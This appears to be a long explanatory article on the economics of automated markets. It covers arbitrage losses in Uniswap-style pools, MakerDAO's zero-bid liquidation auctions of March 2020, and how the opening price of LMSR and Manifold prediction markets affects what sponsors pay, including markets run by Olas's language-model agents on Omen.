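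Regular block times also reduce losses. The 2023 formula assumes that blocks arrive at random intervals, but Ethereum has produced them on a fixed schedule since it abandoned mining. Nezlobin and Tassy (2025), in *Loss-Versus-Rebalancing Under Deterministic and Generalized Block-Times*, derive a formula for fixed intervals and find losses up to 17.4 percent lower than with random intervals of the same average length. For the example pool with a 0.3 percent fee, the reduction is about 16 percent. They also prove that, when blocks are frequent, no other pattern of intervals gives a lower loss.

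These models leave out the risk that an arbitrageur's trade with the pool will fail after they have committed to the other half on a centralized exchange. Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, simulated a cautious arbitrageur whose trades with the pool succeed 35 percent of the time, using prices from July to September 2025. When trades could go through every second instead of every 12 seconds, the number of arbitrage trades rose by 535 percent and their volume by 203 percent. The average trade was therefore about half as large, as one would expect if arbitrageurs corrected smaller gaps more often. The simulation did not measure the effect on liquidity providers. Faster blocks may reduce their losses somewhat less than the square-root rule predicts, because arbitrageurs would start to trade on small gaps that they now avoid as too risky.

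Sudden jumps in price are a bigger problem for the theory. On 9 December 2024, ether went from 3,542 to 3,640 dollars on Binance within one second. Neither a 0.3 percent fee nor a one-second block gives much protection against a jump of nearly 3 percent. *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai, 2026) compares models with and without jumps for one large Uniswap pool in September 2025. The model without jumps predicted an arbitrage profit of 48 dollars a day, while the model with jumps predicted 1,454 dollars. The paper estimates that traders in the pool paid about 2,030 dollars a day to have their trades placed early in blocks, although some of that was for sandwich attacks and other strategies. The dollar figures in the table above are therefore probably too low for a real pool, perhaps by a wide margin.

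### Is the benchmark too generous?

The rebalancing benchmark assumes that an investor can trade any amount at any moment, with no fees and no gap between buying and selling prices, which nobody can do. Willetts and Harrington (2024), in *Rebalancing-versus-Rebalancing*, object that LVR compares pools with an investment that liquidity providers cannot buy. They simulated portfolios of bitcoin, ether and a stablecoin from 2021 to mid-2024 and included realistic trading costs in the benchmark. Pools often did better than trading on a centralized exchange, unless the exchange's fees were very low. Willetts and Harrington work for QuantAMM, which has an interest in the result. Most of the pools they tested also change their target mix of assets over time, unlike Uniswap's.

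Fukasawa (2026) takes the objection further in *Loss-versus-rebalancing with external proportional transaction costs*, showing that LVR is exactly zero if the benchmark also pays trading costs, prices move without jumps and arbitrageurs act immediately. This holds even if the pool charges no fee, as long as the outside exchange has some gap between its buying and selling prices. This is because arbitrageurs trade as soon as the price difference covers their costs, and at that moment the pool gets the same price after fees as the benchmark would get outside.

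Ethereum does not meet those conditions, since blocks are 12 seconds apart and prices jump. The 2023 paper had already noted that arbitrage profits vanish if traders can act continuously and pay any fee at all, which is why its model includes blocks. Fukasawa's result is useful mainly because it shows that providers lose money when, before anyone can trade, the price moves well past the point where arbitrage becomes profitable. Selling ether as it rises and buying it as it falls costs them nothing extra by itself.

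The choice of benchmark matters most to someone deciding whether to put money in a pool or manage it another way. It doesn't affect how much arbitrageurs earn.

### What providers lost and who collected it

Studies disagree about whether fees cover the losses. In the pool of ether and USDC that Milionis and colleagues examined, fees exceeded LVR by about 8 percent of the pool's value over the year, but providers who did nothing to offset the falling price of ether lost about 6 percent. *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity*, a 2024 study of the largest Uniswap pools, found that fees were smaller than arbitrage losses in most of them. Pools on Uniswap's second version earned more per unit of liquidity than those on its third, even with the same 0.3 percent fee. The study suggests that the third version's price ranges may have increased competition among providers.

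*The Price of Liquidity* (2025) examined a large pool with a fee of 0.05 percent. For people who provided liquidity at all prices, LVR over 30-day periods was about 3 percent lower than fee income, so they roughly broke even. Competition would tend to produce that result, because people would deposit more money and share the same fees if fees were well above losses, and would withdraw if fees were well below them. Ordinary traders would then bear much of the cost of arbitrage through the fees they pay. One pool is not enough to establish a general pattern, and the 2024 results suggest that many providers stay in pools where they lose money.

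Arbitrageurs' gains are harder to measure, because only their trade with the pool appears on the blockchain. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) identified likely arbitrage trades between centralized exchanges and Ethereum's decentralized ones, including Uniswap. They then estimated when each firm made the matching trade on a centralized exchange, usually a second or so after the block. From August 2023 to March 2025, 19 firms took in $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades, or about $32 a trade and 10 cents for every $100 traded.

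Three of the firms collected 73 percent of the money. Wintermute and SCP, both professional trading firms, took in about $71 million each, and a firm the researchers call Kayle took in $28 million. By early 2025 the three were collecting about 90 percent of the revenue, and most of the smaller firms had stopped.

An arbitrageur has to be first in the block, so firms pay block builders for that position. By the paper's figures, the 19 firms paid builders about 144 million dollars, or 61 percent of their revenue, and kept about 90 million. SCP paid out 57 million of its 71 million in revenue and made 86 cents on a typical trade. Builders pass some of what they receive on to the validators who accept their blocks.

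Wintermute and SCP each send more than half of their trading volume to a builder they are integrated with, so part of what they pay stays within the same business. A smaller firm, called Shen in the study, spread its trades among several builders and kept $11.8 million of its $18.1 million in revenue. That was almost as much as SCP kept, though SCP had four times the revenue.

The total of 233.8 million dollars could be too high or too low. Wu and colleagues call their method an upper bound for the trades it covers, because it ignores how a firm's own trading moves the price on the centralized exchange. But their rules for recognizing arbitrage are strict and probably miss some of it. For the pool that Ladóczki and colleagues studied, the model with jumps implied nearly twice as much arbitrage volume as similar rules had found.

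### Paying for an accurate price

Arbitrageurs usually defend their trades by saying that somebody has to correct the pool's price. Ladóczki and colleagues describe arbitrage as the only benign way to profit from the order of transactions in a block, and as necessary for AMMs.

The defence is strongest for a busy pool with competing arbitrageurs, where ordinary traders use the corrected price and their fees compensate the providers who paid for the correction. It is much weaker for a pool with few customers, where providers pay for one correction after another and hardly anybody trades in between. The arbitrageurs also rely on a price of ether that Binance already publishes continuously, whereas a prediction market's sponsor pays traders for information that may not be available anywhere else.

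Even where the correction is useful, providers may be paying too much for it. Under the formula, the payment depends on how far the price moved, not on what the correction cost. Firms that can give 61 percent of their revenue to builders and still make a profit would presumably do the same work for less.

Other rules could bring the pool to the same price at a lower cost. Ko and Jeong (2026), in *Partially Active Automated Market Makers*, analyze a pool that makes only part of its funds available in each block. If the example pool offered half, arbitrageurs would make about 318 dollars from the rise to 2,200 instead of 476, although the pool's price would take several blocks to catch up. Designers have also proposed batch auctions, and auctions that sell the right to trade first and give the proceeds to liquidity providers. A pool could also take its price from an outside source, but Milionis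 and colleagues warn that it would then depend on that source being accurate and hard to manipulate.

The concentration of arbitrage in fewer firms could weaken the defence further. The 2023 model assumes that arbitrageurs close every profitable gap at the first opportunity, because a rival will take the profit if they wait. A firm without rivals might earn more by letting the gap widen, which would leave the pool's price wrong for longer. There is no clear sign of this so far. The number of arbitrage trades per day rose about sevenfold between the third quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, even as firms left the market.

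## MakerDAO's zero-bid auctions of March 2020

Bots compete in the auctions of MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum, much as arbitrageurs compete for a pool's stale price. Only this competition kept the auction prices fair. On 12 March 2020, several of the bots stopped bidding for hours, and others bought about $8 million worth of ether for almost nothing.

### How Maker sold seized collateral

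MakerDAO (Maker) issues a dollar stablecoin called Dai. A borrower deposits ether in an account called a vault and receives newly created Dai. In 2020 the ether had to be worth at least 150 percent of the debt. If its value fell below that, anyone could send a transaction that seized the ether and started an auction. Holders of a second token, MKR, vote on Maker's settings and bear its losses. When the auctions raised too little to cover the debts, Maker's programs created and sold new MKR, which diluted the existing holders.

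Most bidders were bots, which Maker calls keepers. *Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO's Liquidation System* (Kjäer, 2021) describes an auction with two stages. Suppose a borrower deposits 50 ether at a price of 200 dollars and borrows 6,000 Dai. Once ether falls below 180 dollars, anybody can trigger the auction, which has to raise 6,780 Dai, the debt plus a 13 percent penalty. Keepers first offer rising amounts of Dai for all 50 ether. Once one of them offers the full 6,780, they compete by accepting less ether for that sum. With ether at 170 dollars, the winner should get about 40 ether, and the borrower gets the other 10 back.

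Maker had set no minimum for the first bid, and a bid won if nobody beat it within 10 minutes. These settings did little harm in a calm market, because rivals would outbid a low bid. Kjäer studied the system's first year, from November 2019, and found that outside 12 and 13 March the median auction brought 97.4 percent of the market price. Short auctions also suited keepers, whose Dai stayed locked up until somebody outbid them or the auction ended. But keepers made little profit at prices so close to the market's, and Kjäer suggests that this may have discouraged people from running them. Only about four keepers were active when the crash came, according to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020).

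Anthony Xie, the founder of a cryptocurrency trading tool, wrote in CoinDesk that angry borrowers wanted to know why Maker's governance had cut the period from three days to 10 minutes. Neither Xie nor MakerDAO's account of the crash gives a date or reason for the cut.

### What happened on 12 March

Stock and cryptocurrency markets both fell that day on fear of the coronavirus pandemic. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* reports that ether dropped 43 percent, from 194 to 111 dollars, its largest one-day fall ever. So many people tried to trade or move their money that Ethereum's average fee for the day rose more than sixfold.

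The congestion also held up Maker's price feed, which Maker already delayed by an hour to give borrowers time to react. At one point the feed showed $166 while ether was trading at about $130. Some borrowers used the extra time to add collateral. When the new price arrived, it was more than 20 percent lower, and many vaults fell below the limit at once. Services that topped up vaults automatically relied on the same feed and failed to rescue many of their customers. Maker started 4,574 ether auctions that week, and no more than 200 in any other week of Kjäer's study.

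Most of the bidding against low offers then stopped. One keeper, run by the system's developer, the Maker Foundation, could not bid for several hours because of technical problems. Another ran out of Dai. Keepers had to sell the ether they won before they could bid again, but the exchanges were congested too, and Dai was so scarce that it traded as high as $1.126. Bidding was also risky while the price of ether kept falling. Xie mentions buyers who bought ether at 170 Dai and resold it at 130 two hours later. The two remaining keepers began to bid zero, or a tiny fraction of one Dai.

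Blocknative's *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday* describes one of these auctions, number 1866. A bot bid zero just before 4 p.m., and the bid reached the blockchain 26 seconds later. After eight minutes an honest keeper sent a much higher bid and offered more than twice the zero bidder's network fee. This bid should have won, but Ethereum processes each account's transactions in numbered order, and the network had dropped an earlier transaction from this keeper because its fee was too low. Everything the keeper sent afterwards was stuck behind the gap. Retrying with ten times the fee made no difference, and by then the 10 minutes were over.

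Between 3 and 4 p.m. almost 800 auctions ended, and at least three-quarters of them sold ether for close to nothing. Prices were more reasonable in the evening, but between 1 and 2 a.m. on 13 March at least half of the auctions again sold ether for close to nothing. The honest keepers eventually found more Dai and outbid the later zero bids.

### Who lost, and how much

The usual figures come from a research group called Whiterabbit. In Xie's account of them, zero bids won 1,462 of 3,994 liquidation auctions (36.6 percent), with collateral worth $8.325 million. Blocknative gives the same numbers. The average of about $5,700 per auction is consistent with the maximum lot of 50 ether at that day's prices.

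Many other auctions also failed to raise the debt and the penalty. Kjäer counted the ether auctions that did:

| Period | Auctions | Raised the full amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2019 to 11 March 2020 | 626 | 606 | 96.8% |
| 12–13 March | 4,094 | 1,210 | 29.6% |
| 14–16 March | 102 | 63 | 61.8% |
| 17 March to 17 November 2020 | 356 | 356 | 100% |

On the two days of the crash, 2,884 auctions raised less than the required amount, about twice the number of zero bids. Some sold ether very cheaply. Others may have sold it at a fair price and still fallen short because the collateral was no longer worth the required amount. In the example above, 50 ether at 130 dollars would bring at most 6,500 dollars, less than the 6,780 required.

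The borrowers and Maker shared the loss of 8.3 million dollars. If a keeper gets the 50 ether in the example for nothing, the borrower loses the ether but keeps the 6,000 Dai, and Maker has 6,000 Dai in circulation without collateral. At the 150 percent limit, the debt is two-thirds of the collateral's value. Two-thirds of 8.3 million is about 5.5 million, close to the shortfall of just over 5.4 million Dai that MakerDAO reported on 1 April.

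Earlier estimates of the shortfall were lower. The Defiant's *Ether Plunge Tests DeFi Giant While Ripple Effects Have Just Begun* (2020) put it at 4 million dollars on 13 March, and Glassnode estimated at least 4.5 million. Auctions kept failing that night and over the next three days, which probably explains part of the difference.

MKR holders covered the gap. By 29 March Maker had created and sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, or about 253 Dai each. The venture firm Paradigm, already a large holder, won 68 percent of those auctions, according to The Block's *MKR auctions conclude with crypto venture firm Paradigm emerging as the biggest winner*.

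The borrowers had no such arrangement. By the same arithmetic, they bore about a third of the loss, but many lost much more because they had spent their Dai on more ether and deposited that too. The largest vault lost about 35,000 ether, worth around $4 million.

Xie collected the arguments that users made on Reddit about compensation. Opponents said the code was public, the borrowers had kept too little collateral, and anyone could have run a keeper to bid for their own vault. They also feared that a payout would weaken the incentives the system depended on. Supporters answered that Maker couldn't expect all its users to be programmers, and that its own website had told them the liquidation penalty would be 13 percent. The second point is hard to answer, since a borrower who believed the website would not have expected to lose everything. Xie thought Maker should take responsibility. MKR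 holders, whose holdings would have been diluted further to pay for compensation, later voted against it.

### Did bots cause the congestion?

In its first statement, written during the crash, MakerDAO said there had been "no hack, no bug", but Glassnode called the zero bids an exploit. These were valid opening bids under Maker's rules, and any rival who could get a transaction through in time could outbid them. The case against the winners would be much stronger if they had also kept rivals from bidding.

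Blocknative argues that the zero-bid auctions were "an engineered event". It recorded transactions waiting in Ethereum's public queue and found that, from exactly 9:00 UTC on 12 March, bots were flooding the queue with transactions at fees far too low to succeed. Whenever the network dropped one, the bot sent a slightly altered copy at the same fee. One transaction had 418 earlier versions in under an hour, and Blocknative saw more than 20 accounts doing this within a single minute. The flood used up space in the queue and made software that estimates fees from waiting transactions underestimate them. Honest keepers then offered fees that were too low, and their bids got stuck.

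That conclusion goes further than the evidence. According to the records, bots made the congestion worse, but nothing in them connects those bots to the accounts that won the auctions. Much of the flooding also happened in the morning, hours before the worst auctions. Blocknative called its findings "in-process" and said the pattern might be related to backrunning, in which bots compete to trade immediately after someone else. The company also sells queue monitoring, so it benefits if people think the queue is dangerous. MakerDAO had written on 1 April that there was too little evidence to support or dismiss a coordinated attack.

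The keepers' own software contributed to the problem. Many keepers did not check whether their earlier transactions had gone through, and Kjäer notes that Maker's keeper had no proper strategy for setting fees. Its developers added one on 13 March.

### Repairs to the rising-price auctions

Also on 13 March, MKR holders voted to extend the 10-minute limit to 6 hours, to give keepers time to get bids through a congested network. They raised the maximum lot from 50 to 500 ether, which meant fewer auctions and transactions. Four days later they voted to accept USDC, a stablecoin issued by a company, as collateral. Keepers could then obtain Dai by depositing USDC, though some members disliked depending on a company's token. MakerDAO's *Executive Vote*, announced the same month, proposed adding a way to freeze liquidations and cutting the delay before governance decisions take effect, from 24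 hours to 4.

Some of the repairs caused new problems. A bid that stands for 6 hours locks up a keeper's Dai for that long, and a shortage of Dai was one reason the keepers had dropped out. New contracts in August 2020 therefore stopped starting auctions once those under way covered 20 million Dai of debt. By mid-November the total had never exceeded 392,000 Dai. MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020) of 7 August proposed urgently reducing the lot from 500 ether to 100 because Maker's engineers had found a risk in the system. MakerDAO's *Collateral Auction Parameter Updates* (2021) records that Maker's risk team asked voters in March 2021 to shorten the time a bid stands from 6 hours to 4.

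Every ether auction from 17 March to the end of Kjäer's study raised the full amount. The hardest test in that period was a fall of about 30 percent in ether's price over four days in September, which gave everyone far more time than the crash had. Borrowers had also become more careful, and in September they rescued 82 percent of the debt at risk of liquidation before an auction could start, compared with 54 percent on 12 and 13 March. The perfect record is therefore weak evidence of how the new settings would have worked with thousands of auctions in a day.

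### Auctions with a falling price

In 2021 Maker began to replace the auction design itself. ChainSecurity's *Liquidations 2.0*, an audit of the new programs, calls the switch from English to Dutch auctions the most notable change. In an English auction the price rises until nobody offers more, while in a Dutch auction it starts high and falls until somebody accepts it.

A keeper in the new auctions pays and receives the collateral immediately, so its money isn't locked in a bid that a rival may beat. It also doesn't need any Dai of its own, because it can take out a flash loan, which it must repay within the same transaction. The keeper borrows Dai, buys the collateral, sells it and repays the loan, and if any step fails, the whole transaction is cancelled. MakerDAO's *The Liquidations 2.0 Upgrade Executive Vote is Live* said that keepers would need only enough ether to pay for their transactions.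 A shortage of Dai is therefore no longer a reason to stop bidding, although the keeper still has to find a buyer for the collateral.

Congestion also does less damage in a falling-price auction. Under the old rules, if an honest bid arrived a minute too late, the ether went for zero. Now a bidder who is a minute late pays a somewhat lower price, unless another keeper has already bought the collateral.

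The new auctions also have a minimum price. MakerDAO's *Max Auction Drawdown* explains that if an auction starts at 100 dollars and the maximum fall is 70 percent, the auction must be reset when the price reaches 30 dollars. The limit is meant to stop sales from continuing "past the point of sanity" when something prevents bids. This limits the damage, but if only one bot could get its transactions through, it could still wait until the price had almost reached 30 dollars and buy at a very large discount.

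Maker still had to choose each auction's starting price, how fast the price would fall and when the auction would reset. ChainSecurity's audit did not cover the choice of these numbers, which a separate project worked out from economic simulations.

Kjäer reported in August 2021 that almost all of the new auctions had covered their debts. The auctions had begun only a few months earlier, and the figures predate later crashes. Kjäer cautioned that it might take a price shock comparable to that of March 2020 to show whether the design worked.

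## Prediction markets that open at a default price

In MakerDAO's auctions, a low opening bid did little harm as long as rivals outbid it. Competition does not protect the sponsor of an automated prediction market in the same way. The sponsor loses the same amount whether one bot corrects the opening price or a thousand compete to do it, and competition affects only which bot gets the money. The opening price is usually set at 50 percent by default, whatever the question, and the sponsor's loss depends on how far that price is from the one at which trading ends.

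### Why an automated market needs a sponsor

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains why obscure questions attract little trading. If only one person knows anything about a question and everyone else is aware of their own ignorance, nobody will bet against that person, so the price never reflects what that person knows. Careful traders should be wary even of popular questions, because one side's gain is the other's loss and whoever proposes a bet may know more.

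Hanson's subsidy solves both problems. It builds on scoring rules, which pay forecasters according to the probability they gave to the actual outcome and are designed so that honest forecasts earn the most on average. In a market scoring rule, anyone can replace the current forecast with their own. They receive the score of their new forecast and pay the score of the one they replaced. Each forecaster pays the previous one, so the sponsor only has to pay the last. The sponsor must also supply an opening forecast for the first forecaster to replace.

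The sponsor's cost depends only on the opening forecast, the final forecast and the outcome. A bot gains nothing by splitting a purchase into a hundred small ones. If a trader moves the price the wrong way, that trader, not the sponsor, pays for the profit of whoever corrects it.

### The cost of a wrong opening price

The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), also Hanson's, is the standard choice for subsidized markets, according to *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010). Traders never handle the scores. They buy the usual one-dollar contracts, here called shares, from a program. If *q*ᵢ is the number of shares the program has sold in outcome *i*, its cost function is

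C(*q*) = *b* × ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*))

A purchase costs whatever it adds to C. For a very small purchase, the price per share is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*)

These prices always add up to one dollar, so they can serve as probabilities. The sponsor chooses *b*. A larger *b* means that moving the price takes more money and the sponsor can lose more.

Before anyone has traded, every *q* is zero, so each of two outcomes costs 50 cents by default. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) notes that Hanson's popular version implicitly assumes the outcomes are equally likely. To open at 80 percent instead, a sponsor can set the starting *q* values as if the program had already sold some shares.

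Suppose that *b* is 100 dollars, the market opens at 50 percent, and public evidence implies a 90 percent probability of the event. A trader who buys until the price reaches 90 cents gets about 219.7 shares for 160.94 dollars, or 73 cents each. The trader makes 58.78 dollars if the event happens and loses 160.94 dollars if it doesn't. The expected profit is 0.9 × 58.78 − 0.1 × 160.94, or about 36.8 dollars, all of it from the sponsor. If the market had opened at 80 percent, the expected profit would be about 3.7 dollars.

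Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, give a formula for any opening price. If the outcome that happens opened at a price of *r* and closed at *p*, the sponsor loses *b* × ln(*p*/*r*). Weighting this loss by the probability of each outcome gives the expected cost:

*b* × Σ *p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

The sum is the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart they are. It is zero only if they are identical. In the example, 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) is 0.368, and multiplying by *b* gives 36.8 dollars. The formula gives the correct expected cost only if trading ends at the true probability.

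The sponsor loses the most, *b* × ln(1/*r*), when traders become certain of the right answer and *p* reaches 1. In a market with two outcomes that opened at 50 percent, this loss is *b* × ln 2, or 69.3 dollars when *b* is 100 dollars. With *n* outcomes and equal opening prices, the maximum loss is *b* × ln *n*, a bound that *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) calls well known.

The table shows both costs for an event with a true probability of 90 percent.

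| Opening price | Expected cost if trading ends at 90% | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $175.8 | $230.3 |
| 50% | $36.8 | $69.3 |
| 80% | $3.7 | $160.9 |
| 90% | $0 | $230.3 |
| 99% | $14.4 | $460.5 |

The last column shows part of the appeal of opening at 50 percent. That price has the smallest worst-case loss, so it suits a sponsor with a fixed budget and no opinion. A sponsor who opens at 80 percent loses much less on average, but could lose 160.9 dollars if traders correctly predict that the event won't happen. Lowering *b* to about 43 dollars would bring the maximum loss back down to 69.3 dollars, but the price would then move more than twice as easily, making the market less useful to anyone who wants to place a large bet.

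### What the sponsor gets for the money

Hanson thinks of the subsidy as a prize for information. Hanson (1993), which proposed an early version of the idea, describes a research sponsor who wants to know how far the sea will rise but doesn't know who could find out, or how. The sponsor subsidizes an automatic broker that trades in the possible answers, and whoever improves the sponsor's estimates can profit. Hanson uses "answering" the question to mean changing the probabilities that the sponsor gives to the possible answers.

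When a market opens at a default of 50 percent, the sponsor's payment no longer reflects how much the sponsor's beliefs change. If the sponsor already thinks an event is 90 percent likely, moving the price from 50 to 90 percent doesn't change that belief but still costs 36.8 dollars. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) therefore advises sponsors to open at their own beliefs, which minimizes the expected payment.

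A market that opens at 50 percent always costs its sponsor 69.3 dollars if traders end up certain of the outcome. In the example, an average of 36.8 dollars of that, more than half, pays traders to move the price to 90 percent, which adds no new information because anybody who followed the news could have done it. The other 32.5 dollars pays them to find out whether the event, which has a 90 percent chance, will happen. A sponsor who opened the market at 90 percent would expect to pay only the 32.5 dollars.

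The rest of the subsidy can also be wasted if traders become certain only because the result is in the news before the market closes. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes *b* as the price the sponsor pays per unit of information. It suggests lowering *b* once key information becomes public, since the sponsor then gets it for free.

The default is defensible for small markets. With *b* at 1 dollar, opening at 50 percent instead of 90 costs 37 cents, less than paying somebody to think about the question. But a site that opened 1,000 such questions with *b* at 100 dollars would expect to pay about 36,800 dollars for information that was already public.

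A sponsor can also pay for the same information several times. If a site opens separate markets on three basketball games and on every combination of them, seven markets in all, a trader who knows something about the first game can profit from it in four of them. With *b* at 100 dollars and equal opening prices, the sponsor could lose up to about 832 dollars across the seven markets, compared with at most about 208 in a single market covering all eight possible results. However, calculating prices for the single market quickly becomes impractical as the number of games grows.

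Moshrefi and colleagues tested this problem using recorded trades from the exchange Kalshi in combination bets on 83 professional basketball games. When they ran the trades through separate automated markets, the operator lost 174,050 dollars in total. With a design that passes information from simpler markets to the combinations, the operator made 31 dollars. The loss is hypothetical, since regulation bars Kalshi from taking a side in its customers' trades. Traders who faced those prices might also have bet differently.

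### Manifold's 50 percent start

Manifold, founded in 2021, hosts more prediction markets than any other site, according to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). Its users write the questions and bet mainly in mana, a play currency worth about a cent per unit in 2023. A user who creates a market pays for its opening liquidity. An early Manifold document calls this payment "a true subsidy, not a bet". If the user pays 100 mana, Manifold's software puts 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares into a pool.

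In 2023 Manifold wrote that all its markets start at 50 percent. The price then follows the constant-product rule, as in a Uniswap pool, with YES and NO shares in place of ether and dollars. The price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool. When a trader pays 1 mana, the program turns it into one YES share and one NO share, adds both to the pool, and gives the trader enough shares of the chosen kind to return the product of the two share counts to its previous value.

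If the true probability is 90 percent, a trader who pays 200 mana can take 266.7 YES shares from this pool. The pool then holds 33.3 YES and 300 NO shares, and the price rises to 90 percent. On average, the trader's shares are worth 240 mana, for an expected profit of 40 mana before fees, and the creator's remaining shares are worth 60 mana. A creator who asks a question with such an obvious answer gives away two-fifths of the subsidy, mostly to the first person or program to notice. According to Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?*, creators get back less when the final price is more correct.

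A subsidy can pay traders for moving a default price toward a base rate or for adding new information, and a market from May 2023 showed the two separately. A user asked whether another well-known statement on the risks of AI would appear by the end of the month. Traders quickly pushed the price down from 50 to 10 percent, based only on how few such statements appear in any ten days. Then people who knew about a coming statement from the Center for AI Safety began to buy YES shares, and some of them joked in the comments to disguise this. The statement came out on 30 May. One signatory, who had stayed up refreshing the page, moved the price from 59 to 92 percent about 24 minutes before the center announced it on Twitter.

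The early sellers had sold against the default price, as a bot would, and anyone who kept their NO shares to the end lost. Their estimate of 10 percent may still have been sensible given what they knew. The insiders supplied information that the creator couldn't have found in the news, although the Center for AI Safety had wanted it kept secret and asked for the market to be removed.

Sports questions on Manifold suit bots because bookmakers publish odds that a program can copy. In a discussion on the site, the operator of a sports bot called Yuna proposed letting creators stop bots from taking the prices on offer in their markets, while still allowing bots to post offers for others to accept. The operator compared mispriced questions to easter eggs that people enjoy finding, and complained that Manifold had built a maze full of them and then built its own bot, acc, to collect them.

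A creator of basketball markets complained that two bots were sometimes the only bettors, and that creators earned no bonus for bots' bets. Other users wanted the bots to stay. A daily sports bettor thought that suppressing the best and fastest information to keep people entertained would set a bad precedent, and that losing to a bot taught people how good bookmakers' odds are. Another user pointed out that bots help keep prices accurate, which is the purpose of the site.

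Yuna's operator had the better argument on sports. Nobody needs a second copy of the bookmakers' odds, and a creator who wants one could look up the odds before opening the market. But the discussion included no figures for how much the bots made. Odds also change throughout a game, so the bots probably made much of their profit from outdated prices rather than from the 50 percent opening price. Traders put the chance that Manifold would adopt the proposal before 2025 at 9 percent.

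Manifold changed its subsidies because some users would add one to a market, make a prediction and then withdraw the subsidy, which made their profit records look better. According to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?*, users can no longer withdraw subsidies, and Manifold adds new ones gradually and at random. As a side benefit, bots can't wait for a single large deposit. Manifold also paid 10,000 mana to a user who reported a way to exploit withdrawals.

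Manifold has also moved more of the cost to creators. Under its *Guidance for running a market*, a creator earned 5 mana for each of the first 50 traders and 1 mana for each later one, and Manifold added some liquidity itself. A user recalls in *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle* (November 2025) that these rewards depended on a special status that the site dropped the year before. Another post, *Keep giving market creators more tools* (2025), describes nearly all markets as now "fully subsidized by only the creator". Creators therefore have more reason to care about the opening price, because they bear the loss themselves.

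### Who corrects a wrong price, and how fast

The argument so far assumes that somebody corrects a wrong price promptly. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 Manifold markets. They randomly chose whether to bet each market's price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5 points or leave it alone, then recorded prices hourly for 30 days and again after 60 days. At 60 days, prices were still higher where they had bet YES and lower where they had bet NO.

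Other traders had undone part of the change, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. The effect faded more in markets that had more traders, more trading volume or a duplicate on another platform. A second experiment, in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that some traders treat the price as evidence, and so come to believe a wrong price. Traders also earn very little by correcting a small error. In a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares, moving a correct price of 50 percent to 55 takes about 10.6 mana, and the trader who moves it back can expect to make half a mana. The 40-point error in the earlier example was worth 40 mana, 80 times as much. Bots therefore have a strong reason to correct a badly wrong default but hardly any reason to correct a slightly wrong one.

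The experiment changed prices in existing markets, so it is only indirect evidence about opening prices. In Galanis's laboratory markets with language-model agents, the opening price made little difference on average. If traders correct opening errors as they corrected the experiment's price changes, they do so best where another platform already publishes a probability, which is also where the sponsor learns least from the correction.

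Only a few traders seem to supply much information. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) studied Almanis, a platform that ran LMSR markets on politics, finance and other subjects from December 2015 to May 2017 and paid participants about $105,000 in total. Several of the researchers worked for Dysrupt Labs, which operated the platform.

An informed trader should push the price back whenever others move it away from what the trader thinks is right. To find people who did this, the researchers compared the price just after each trader's trade with the price when that trader returned. On average, 7.3 percent of a market's traders behaved this way, or about three people in each of the 152 markets. Their trades made prices more accurate. Everyone else's trades, taken together, looked like noise, and the larger ones made prices less accurate.

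The published version of the study (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) adds that these few traders made more on average than a theoretical minimum for informed trading, while the others did not. The members of this small group changed from market to market. Even the person who fitted the pattern most often did so in 64 markets but not in 42 others.

The study does not show how much of this profit came from opening prices. Its method requires at least three trades by the same person in the same market, so it would not detect a bot that corrected the opening price once and left. Some participants on Almanis made money more crudely, by opening several accounts and deliberately losing points to one of them, which then ranked high enough to claim a large share of the monthly prize money.

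### Omen's markets, where agents sit on both sides

On Omen, a prediction market on the low-cost blockchain Gnosis Chain, automated agents both pay the subsidy and compete for it. They belong to a project called Olas, whose trading agent has run there since 2023. Olas' *The Prediction Agent Economy*, written by one of its founders, describes four kinds of agent. Creators turn current events into questions and put money into the new markets. Traders watch for these markets and pay researcher agents for a probability. After the event, closers look up the answer so that the market can pay out.

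The agents use language models to make forecasts. Olas's *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) lists an upgrade to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 among the past year's improvements. By Olas's own count, its prediction agents have made more than 13 million transactions, 10 million of them between agents. These figures measure activity, not the number of bets, since a single bet can involve several transactions and a payment from a trader to a researcher counts the same as a wager.

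The creator agents are nearly ideal targets for extraction. The founder writes that they "don't really have a profit motive" and more or less follow fixed instructions to make new markets. A human creator on Manifold who keeps losing mana on obvious questions may stop asking them, but a creator agent will keep asking them until its owner changes the program.

Little money was at stake, at least at the beginning. For a 2023 programming contest, Olas' *Coding Clairvoyance* lists 900 markets between August and October, each with 10 xDAI of liquidity. xDAI, Gnosis Chain's own currency, is worth about a dollar. If creators put in nothing else, traders could together take at most 9,000 xDAI from them.

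How much of that the traders could expect to win depends on the opening prices, which Olas's descriptions of the system leave out. If the markets opened at 50 percent and used the same formula as Manifold, the first trader would have made about 4 xDAI on a question whose answer was 90 percent likely based on public information. Traders would have had much less to gain if the creators had first bought a forecast from the researchers and opened the market at that price. Nothing in the founder's account suggests that the creators did this, although the traders bought the same kind of forecast minutes or hours later.

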